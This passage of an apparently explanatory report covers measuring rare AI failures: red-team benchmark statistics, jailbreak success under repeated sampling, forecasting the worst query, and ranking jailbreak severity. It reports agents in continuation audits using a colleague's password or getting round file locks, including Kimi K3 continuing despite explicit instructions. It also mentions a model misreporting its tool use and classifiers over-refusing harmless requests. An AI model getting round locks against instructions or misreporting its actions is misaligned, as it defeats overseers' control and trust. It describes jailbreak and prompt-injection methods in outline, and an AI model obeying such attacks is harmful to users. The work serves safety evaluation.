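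WildChat was a much poorer guide to failures involving tools. Errors in the six categories most closely tied to tool use were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from the answer alone, roughly tripled.

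Public logs allow comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model invents high-stakes scenarios to test another. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models in the same order.

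This agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model will act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more mundane explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as inventing facts or complying too readily. The ranking might also be biased, because the judge is an OpenAI model and might be lenient toward its own family. The researchers got almost the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

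For coding agents, outsiders can start from public coding sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real sessions partway through and had a model continue each one towards a chosen temptation. In one version, the agent's own password fails while a colleague's is in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent needs to edit is locked.

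In a sample of 90 continuations, a judge chose the continuation over an unrelated real session 42% of the time. It chose untouched originals 43% of the time and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 audits, no agent said outright that it was being tested, and five audits showed possible signs of suspicion.

Lim and Neo's method is closer to red teaming than to forecasting. The rate of unwanted behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mainly on the temptation, and the researchers don't know how often each temptation arises in real work. But testers can use the method to look for a particular failure in a believable setting. It also showed that when the project's instructions explicitly forbade getting round file locks, two of the three agents stopped but Kimi K3 continued, a difference that might matter to a buyer.

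### What replay leaves out

The conversations in OpenAI's study came only from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and all traffic from the API, which developers use to build their own products, and they left coding sessions out of the main forecasts. Someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share their data, and someone running an automated attack would probably use the API. The forecasts may therefore be least reliable for the people most determined to misuse a model.

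The simulation replaces only one reply, so the candidate model always continues a conversation that an earlier model helped shape. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but predicting some failures may require it. For replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 32.1. Dependence can build over many exchanges, which might explain the underestimate, although an inaccurate simulated environment could produce the same error.

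Users also learn what a new model is good at and give it different work. Attackers have the most reason to change what they do, because a jailbreak written for the old model may fail on the new one. If a developer has blocked the jailbreaks in last month's traffic, replaying that traffic will show few successful attacks, and the forecast will miss the jailbreaks that people invent after release.

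Comparing the forecast failure rate with the rate measured after release can't reveal every mistake, because the same grader measures both. If the grader misses a subtle form of deception in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

The clearest gap is in predicting very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure below that limit could still occur up to 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI describes the method as "a complement to, not a replacement for" red teaming and other stress tests.

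## How can testers measure failures too rare to sample?

Suppose a developer puts 520 harmful requests to a model, and the model refuses every one. AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, is exactly this size. The result sounds reassuring, but a model with a small failure rate would often pass the same test. If each request has an independent chance p of producing a failure, the chance of a clean result is

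(1 − p)⁵²⁰

The chance of seeing no failures is 5% when the failure rate p is 0.57%, so 0.57% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At that rate, a million harmful requests drawn from the same distribution would produce about 5,700 failures. This estimate doesn't apply to a million ordinary chats. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure is 3 ÷ n.

### How many prompts a clean result needs

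Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how large a test must be for failures of different rarity.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
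| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last column compares a model that has the stated failure rate with one that fails half as often. It gives the number of clean results that would multiply the odds in favour of the safer model by ten.

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so these suites can provide good evidence about failures that occur once in 100 prompts but almost none about failures that occur once in 10,000. Kaur argues that critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks close to worthless, and the first row of the table supports this.

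A single failure in 520 prompts can even be evidence of safety. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five of the prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate should fail two or three, so exactly one failure is more likely with the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, testers can hardly distinguish the two models with 520 prompts, because one failure is only 1.5 times as likely with the riskier model, and no failures only 1.3 times as likely with the safer one.

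Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 22.6%.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

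1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of thumb, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends that developers model the clustering directly when they publish a bound.

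Sampling several replies to each prompt creates a similar difficulty. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had drawn a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per reply, which is the rate that matters to users.

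### Test prompts and ordinary messages

Adding test prompts doesn't help if they differ too much from what the model will receive. For example, a model that failed on every Finnish request could pass an English benchmark of any length.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using one measure based on shared words and another based on meaning. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the users' messages was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the chat logs, so combining them would not produce a sample of ordinary use.

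Some of this gap was inevitable, because the benchmarks contain only harmful requests and most people in the chat logs wanted something else. Kaur also stresses that the comparison measures distance from ordinary use, not from real attacks. A benchmark could differ from everyday messages and still closely resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

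### Attacks that succeed on every model

A skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts, but only if it works much better on unsafe models than on safe ones. Let u be its chance of success against an unsafe model and s its chance against a safe one. The odds that the model is unsafe then change by these factors:

after a successful attack, they rise by u ÷ s

after a failed attack, they fall by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − u)

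Kaur illustrates the point with invented success rates like these:

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Factor after a success | Factor after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

With the attack in the top row, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000. The attack in the bottom row provides no evidence about whether the model is unsafe, whether it succeeds or fails. Yet a paper that reported only the success rate against unsafe models would give 90% for all three attacks.

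An attack can count as a success against a safe model if the request was never harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of ten prompts about political activities, they found only one where any answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

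To estimate u, a tester needs a reference model known to have the flaw. Companies often build such models, but Kaur found that they almost never report how often their attacks succeed on these models. The estimate will also be too high if the model under test recognises the attack as a test and hides the behaviour.

Testers must also count an expert's 100 messages as one trial, not 100, when each message responds to the model's last reply. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different person or a fresh run of the program.

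### Comparing success rates

Researchers often give competing attacks different numbers of tries. One team reported that varying the settings used to sample replies succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 tries at each request, while GCG's final string had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

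They also gave Llama 2 7B the 160 prompts with no jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the prompts, the judge classed at least one reply as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts were harmless, so the 83% does not measure danger. But if a jailbreak barely beats plain repetition, most of its success may come from the number of tries.

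Judges can distort a comparison between two models even when they are equally accurate on both. In one example, each model gives a harmful reply half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first model and flags more harmless replies from the second.

If two studies differ only in the number of tries, a tester can estimate what a higher number would have produced. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the formula

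success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty, and is small when many of them almost never succeed. If an attack succeeds on 40% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 76%. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method.

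The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random small changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first try but better by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues warn that α is specific to a set of requests, so the forecast may not hold for another set.

### Forecasting the worst query

A deployed model will receive inputs that no tester has tried, and one of them may be more dangerous than anything in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst one will be. Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. These probabilities can differ greatly even when every answer in a test was a refusal. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples is much closer to working than one that does so once in a million.

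Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries drawn from the traffic. It can be low even when aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all n queries, is high, because many small chances add up.

The forecast has three steps. The tester first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The tester then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them:

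log(share of queries that score above s) ≈ a × s + b

Finally, the tester extends the line to find the score that only one query in n will exceed:

forecast score = −(log n + b) ÷ a

(The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from its previous line.)

Converting the forecast score back into a probability gives the estimate of worst-query risk. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that describes the largest values in many kinds of random sample.

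Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

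Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries about each. In most of the tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less compute than sampling many complete answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

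Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time, which makes it worse for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

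In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tried inputs that were not attacks. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then forecast how likely Claude would be to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that sought power, under the worst set of instructions. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

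### Forecasts that miss a rare kind of input

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past traffic will represent future traffic for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. An attacker whose query is refused will revise it or run a search for a better one, rather than draw another at random from past traffic, and may find a query far more dangerous than the line predicts.

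The forecast can also fail when the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed this with a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts came from four families of readable jailbreak, and 0.32% ended in strings optimised with GCG. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised string, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to readable jailbreaks doesn't reflect how well the optimised strings work, so the forecast was too low.

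When the researchers changed the distribution by drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Forecasts based on real messages can also be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only about a third of cases, probably in part because one model had written all their queries about a substance from the same instructions. Toxic messages from thousands of people are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind.

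Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger trained models and found no leaks. But the training data included optimised strings, so the forecast could account for these strings only after someone had run the search.

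### Sampling from an unsafe copy

All these forecasts require elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by asking the same question repeatedly takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. The researchers gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

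The judge's mistakes may account for part of the increase. If each request got 10,000 answers, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but don't report a false-alarm rate low enough to rule this out.

They reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers much more often, and sample answers from the copy. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

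weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers sampled.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so half the time. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original, each has a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimated rate of harmful answers is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

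The method produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works only if the copy gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original occasionally fails in a way that the copy almost never does, a modest sample will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

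Because these estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could study how wording affects the probability of harm. They had another model, Grok 3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to write jailbreaks. Rewording a request often changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

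That example exaggerates the typical effect, because it compares one wording with the worst of 25. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A user can reach the more dangerous version without an optimiser, by choosing a different verb or adjective. A benchmark that contains a single wording of each request may therefore give a very poor estimate of how the model will respond when people ask in their own words.

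The researchers then used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. Because they had split the paraphrases at random, versions of the same request would usually have appeared in both groups. Predicting the worst case for new requests would be harder.

### Finding rare inputs without losing the probability

Angell's method starts with a query that the tester already has. Testers can also apply importance sampling to the inputs, by choosing questions that a model is likely to get wrong and correcting the estimated failure rate for this selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used this approach and found that failure rates differed by up to 2.4 times among models with accuracies above 99.9%.

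The approach doesn't work when the search finds no failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, existing searches over text often found no input that produced the output, so the estimated probability was zero. Searching over internal activations avoided many of these zero estimates, but the experiments used models with only one to four layers, far smaller than any chatbot.

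Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on which errors are worse. One of their methods was usually more accurate overall, while an older one tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method, since missing a failure could do far more harm than investigating a false alarm.

Another option is to split a tiny probability into larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to study prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. A tester starts with random prompts, keeps the worst tenth, and generates variations that are at least as bad. The tester then keeps the worst tenth of those, and continues until some prompts pass the chosen threshold. If this takes three rounds and 40% of the final group pass,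 the estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004

The method needs only the model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases it took as few as 200 evaluations.

However, the probability applies to an unusual set of prompts. A fixed procedure turns random numbers into sequences of tokens from another model's vocabulary, and the results probably look nothing like what users type. Eshra and colleagues call their figures "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The figures are useful for comparing two models under the same conditions. To estimate how many of its customers would receive a runaway answer, a company would need to start from its customers' prompts.

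### What a discovered failure proves

An ordinary optimised search does not track how probable its inputs are. GCG, for instance, keeps only the candidates that bring the model closest to complying. The final success rate reflects how well the search worked, and would be the same even if the successful strings never appeared in real traffic.

The search does show that the failure exists and that someone with the same access and computing power can reach it. Even a single case is strong evidence. Under Kaur's formula, reproducing a harmful answer with a procedure that gives false positives 1% of the time multiplies the odds that the model can produce such an answer by 100. A clean benchmark result barely changes those odds, because a model with a rare failure would usually pass too. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as an "existence proof" and object only when researchers treat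 the success rate as a measurement of safety.

An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, but that it can also miss failures by getting stuck or searching the wrong kind of input. For example, a tester who tried only GCG strings on GPT-4o would have missed its weakness to harmful requests reworded in the past tense.

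To estimate the rate of a discovered failure, a tester needs to know how often the string works and how often people will send it. The tester can measure the first by sampling repeatedly, but the search gives no information about the second. Suppose a string works half the time. If attackers send it 20 times in a million messages, it will cause about 10 failures. If somebody posts the same string on a popular forum and users send it to the same model 20,000 times, it will cause about 10,000.

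## Which failures should developers fix first?

One way to rank known failures is to multiply how often each kind happens by how much damage it does. For a class of failures,

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × harm per success

For ordinary traffic, an attempt is any conversation in which the failure could happen, and a success is one in which it does. Developers could instead use a worst-case rule and first fix the most harmful outcome that anyone can reach, however few people try for it.

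### One billion conversations a week

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a week, and one unit of harm is the damage from an ordinary failure, such as a made-up fact that wastes someone's afternoon.

| Class | Attempts | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
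| Plain misuse | 100,000 | 5% | 10 | 50,000 |
| Optimised attack | 10 | 50% | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| The same attack, after someone shares the string | 1,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |

Before anyone shares the string, plain misuse and the optimised attack tie for first. The worst-case rule would rank the optimised attack first even if only one person a year tried it. After the string spreads, both rules rank the optimised attack first.

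These totals are only a starting point, because a fix rarely removes a whole class of failures. Developers need to rank fixes by how much harm each prevents for the effort it takes. Halving plain misuse would prevent 25,000 units of harm, more than eliminating every ordinary failure. But if halving it took a year, and an engineer could remove the single cause of the ordinary failures in a day, the engineer should do that first.

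The success rate is the easiest term to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Multiplying these rates by the number of attempts would overstate the harm from one persistent person, who gains little from a second copy of the same instructions. For severe requests, counting the people who eventually succeed makes more sense. If someone made 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 51% with Astra and 95% with Gemini, so the fourfold difference per attempt would shrink to less than twofold.

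### Sharing, uncertain harm and switching

The number of attempts can rise suddenly if somebody posts the string. If there is a 1% chance of that in any week, the string's expected harm for that week is 99% of 50,000 plus 1% of 5 million, or 99,500. This small chance of sharing nearly doubles the expected harm, which would otherwise equal that of plain misuse.

Harm per success is much harder to estimate. Suppose experts see a 90% chance that the optimised attack does 1,000 units of harm per success instead of 10,000, and a 10% chance that it does a million. A developer who used the most likely figure would get 5,000 units a week and rank the attack last. A developer who weighted the two figures by their probabilities would get an average of 100,900 per success, or 504,500 a week, and rank it first. The weighted average is the right figure for an expected-harm calculation, but nearly all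 of it comes from the unlikely case.

Attackers can also switch methods when a developer blocks one, so the benefit of a fix depends on what they do next:

harm removed = attempts × (old success rate − success rate of the next-best method) × harm per success

If the ten attackers can fall back on a role-play prompt that works 40% of the time, blocking the string prevents only 10,000 of the 50,000 units. Removing every ordinary failure also prevents 10,000 units, and that figure needs no reduction for fallback prompts because ordinary users aren't trying to get made-up facts.

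An attacker who can't jailbreak one company's model may turn to another's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Further strengthening the defences of the two more resistant models would reduce harm through those products, but it would do little to stop an attacker who has $300 and is willing to use any model. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all developers, made up of defences that some of them already use.

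### The cost of refusing honest users

A fix can also do harm of its own. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that developers rank findings by a risk assessment and then check that each fix has not created a new problem. With safety filters, the usual problem is refusing people who have done nothing wrong:

net benefit = harm removed − (harmless requests refused × cost of each refusal)

Suppose a filter stops the optimised attack completely but blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000, and each of these refusals does a tenth of a unit of harm. The filter then refuses a million harmless conversations a week, doing 100,000 units of harm to prevent 50,000. It is worth having only if the developer expects the string to spread. If the developer can apply the filter only to the 1% of conversations that touch on the dangerous subject, the harm from refusals falls to 1,000 units, and the filter is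 worth having even if only ten attackers use the string.

Claude Fable 5 had a filter of this kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, as a "safety margin" against missing dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. US officials learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it.

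Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic's tests are right, the expected-harm formula would have ranked this fix low, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But the company had other reasons to hurry, since its product was off the market. It also had an interest in describing the jailbreak as minor. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while the model was still offline, noted that the severity remained contested.

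Anthropic made each mistaken block less disruptive by passing the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Product comparisons are also starting to account for refusals. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

### How developers and bounty programmes rank jailbreaks

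After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four properties:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
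- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Adding scores may look inconsistent with a formula that multiplies, but the two can amount to the same thing. Since

log(attempts × success rate × harm) = log(attempts) + log(success rate) + log(harm)

adding points is equivalent to multiplying if each point stands for a fixed ratio, such as ten times as much. Anthropic intends each level of the final scale to be several times as serious as the one below. It also rates any jailbreak with no capability gain as 0, whatever its other scores, just as zero harm makes the whole product zero. The match is loose, though, because nobody has shown that a point for discoverability and a point for capability gain represent the same ratio.

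Capability gain accounts for whether attackers could switch to another tool. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0. Assessors may raise the calculated severity level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they may never lower it. A developer therefore cannot lower a jailbreak's level on the grounds that account monitoring would probably catch anyone who used it.

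Other schemes use similar criteria. CNAS proposes that US agencies judge how many subjects a jailbreak covers, whether it keeps working through long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, based on the number of models and vendors affected, the range of subjects and the danger of the output. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating in November that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

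Companies also pay more for broader jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions, and $10,000 for getting all ten answered with several prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Xander Davies, who tests models with several leading developers, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team looks for universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. A single toxic reply is of little use to someone attempting such a project.

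Most of the bounties open to everybody exclude jailbreaks. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, a person who got forbidden content in their own session earned nothing, and neither did someone who obtained an answer already available online. For reports that did qualify, the reward depended on impact and probability:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
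|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

The grid is symmetrical, so an unlikely, high-impact flaw earned the same reward as a likely, low-impact one. This matches expected harm if each step down in probability cancels a step up in impact. But if a high-impact flaw does 10,000 times as much damage as a low-impact one and is only 100 times less likely, the grid undervalues it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google moved AI flaws to a separate programme in October 2025. That programme also excludes jailbreaks, and SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't the right way to deal with content problems.

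OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks from the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March 2026, though it runs private programmes for biological risks. The bounty covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easy to check but is a poor measure of harm. An attack that works 10% of the time on a web page that 1,000 agents read causes 100 hijackings, while one that works 50% of the time on a page that 100 agents read causes 50.

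Microsoft rates prompt injections and small changes to inputs by the same standard. It rates either as critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data without that user clicking anything, and one level lower if the user has to click. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit. It does not rate the severity of harmful content. For those reports, it decides only whether they are in scope, based partly on whether the information is already public.

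Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and CNAS all consider realism, by which they mean whether an attacker could carry out the attack and gain something from it. None of their criteria lowers a rating because the text is gibberish. But Google required anyone reporting an odd input to show a believable way for an attacker to benefit, much as Gilmer and colleagues had asked of research on images. A string that anyone can copy from a forum would get the top score for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, even if no one could have written it by hand.

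These schemes rely on judgement, often the developer's own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that companies usually grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules that differ from one company to the next, and have a reason to understate what they find. They want public rules and an independent body to apply them. Software security specialists score severity and the likelihood of attack separately, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the new proposals with both kinds of score. The likelihood score, EPSS, uses records of past attacks to estimate the chance that criminals will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Developers would need much better records of real jailbreaks to produce an equivalent.

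### Matching the remedy to the failure

The best remedy depends on who causes the failure and whether they will try to get round the fix.

| Failure | First remedy to consider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users receive a bad reply | Training or a product change | The fix may alter other behaviour |
| People ask plainly for harmful help | Training on harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | Intent is often unclear |
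| People copy a known jailbreak | Filters on inputs and outputs | Attackers can adapt the text |
| Someone searches for a new jailbreak | Detection across accounts | Attackers can spread the work over many accounts |
| A planted instruction hijacks an agent | Limits on what the agent may do | The agent becomes less useful |
| An expert seeks exceptionally dangerous help | Identity checks and restricted access | Honest experts face delays |

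Developers can easily overlook product changes as a way to address failures. OpenAI could have responded to calculator hacking by retraining the model, but showing users which tool the model had actually used would also have revealed that it had not run a search. Requiring an agent to ask before sending money makes it safer, even if the text that hijacks it is very strange.

Account-level detection works only if banned users stay banned. OpenAI pays for reports of ways to evade suspensions or its checks for automated activity, though the same programme excludes jailbreaks. This is sensible because one flaw in these controls can weaken the defence against every attack that takes many attempts.

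Access limits suit requests that can be dangerous or routine depending on who makes them. Security professionals write exploits every day, for example, but Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block such work until the company has better ways to identify trustworthy users. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. Because the strongest measures affect everyone, CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. Responses range from patching the jailbreak to checking identities or, in extreme cases, closing public access. CNAS also suggests protecting likely targets, for instance by strengthening computer systems that a jailbroken model could help people attack.

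Developers usually need several remedies at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists training for good behaviour, sealed test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring.

### Managing attacks without a robust model

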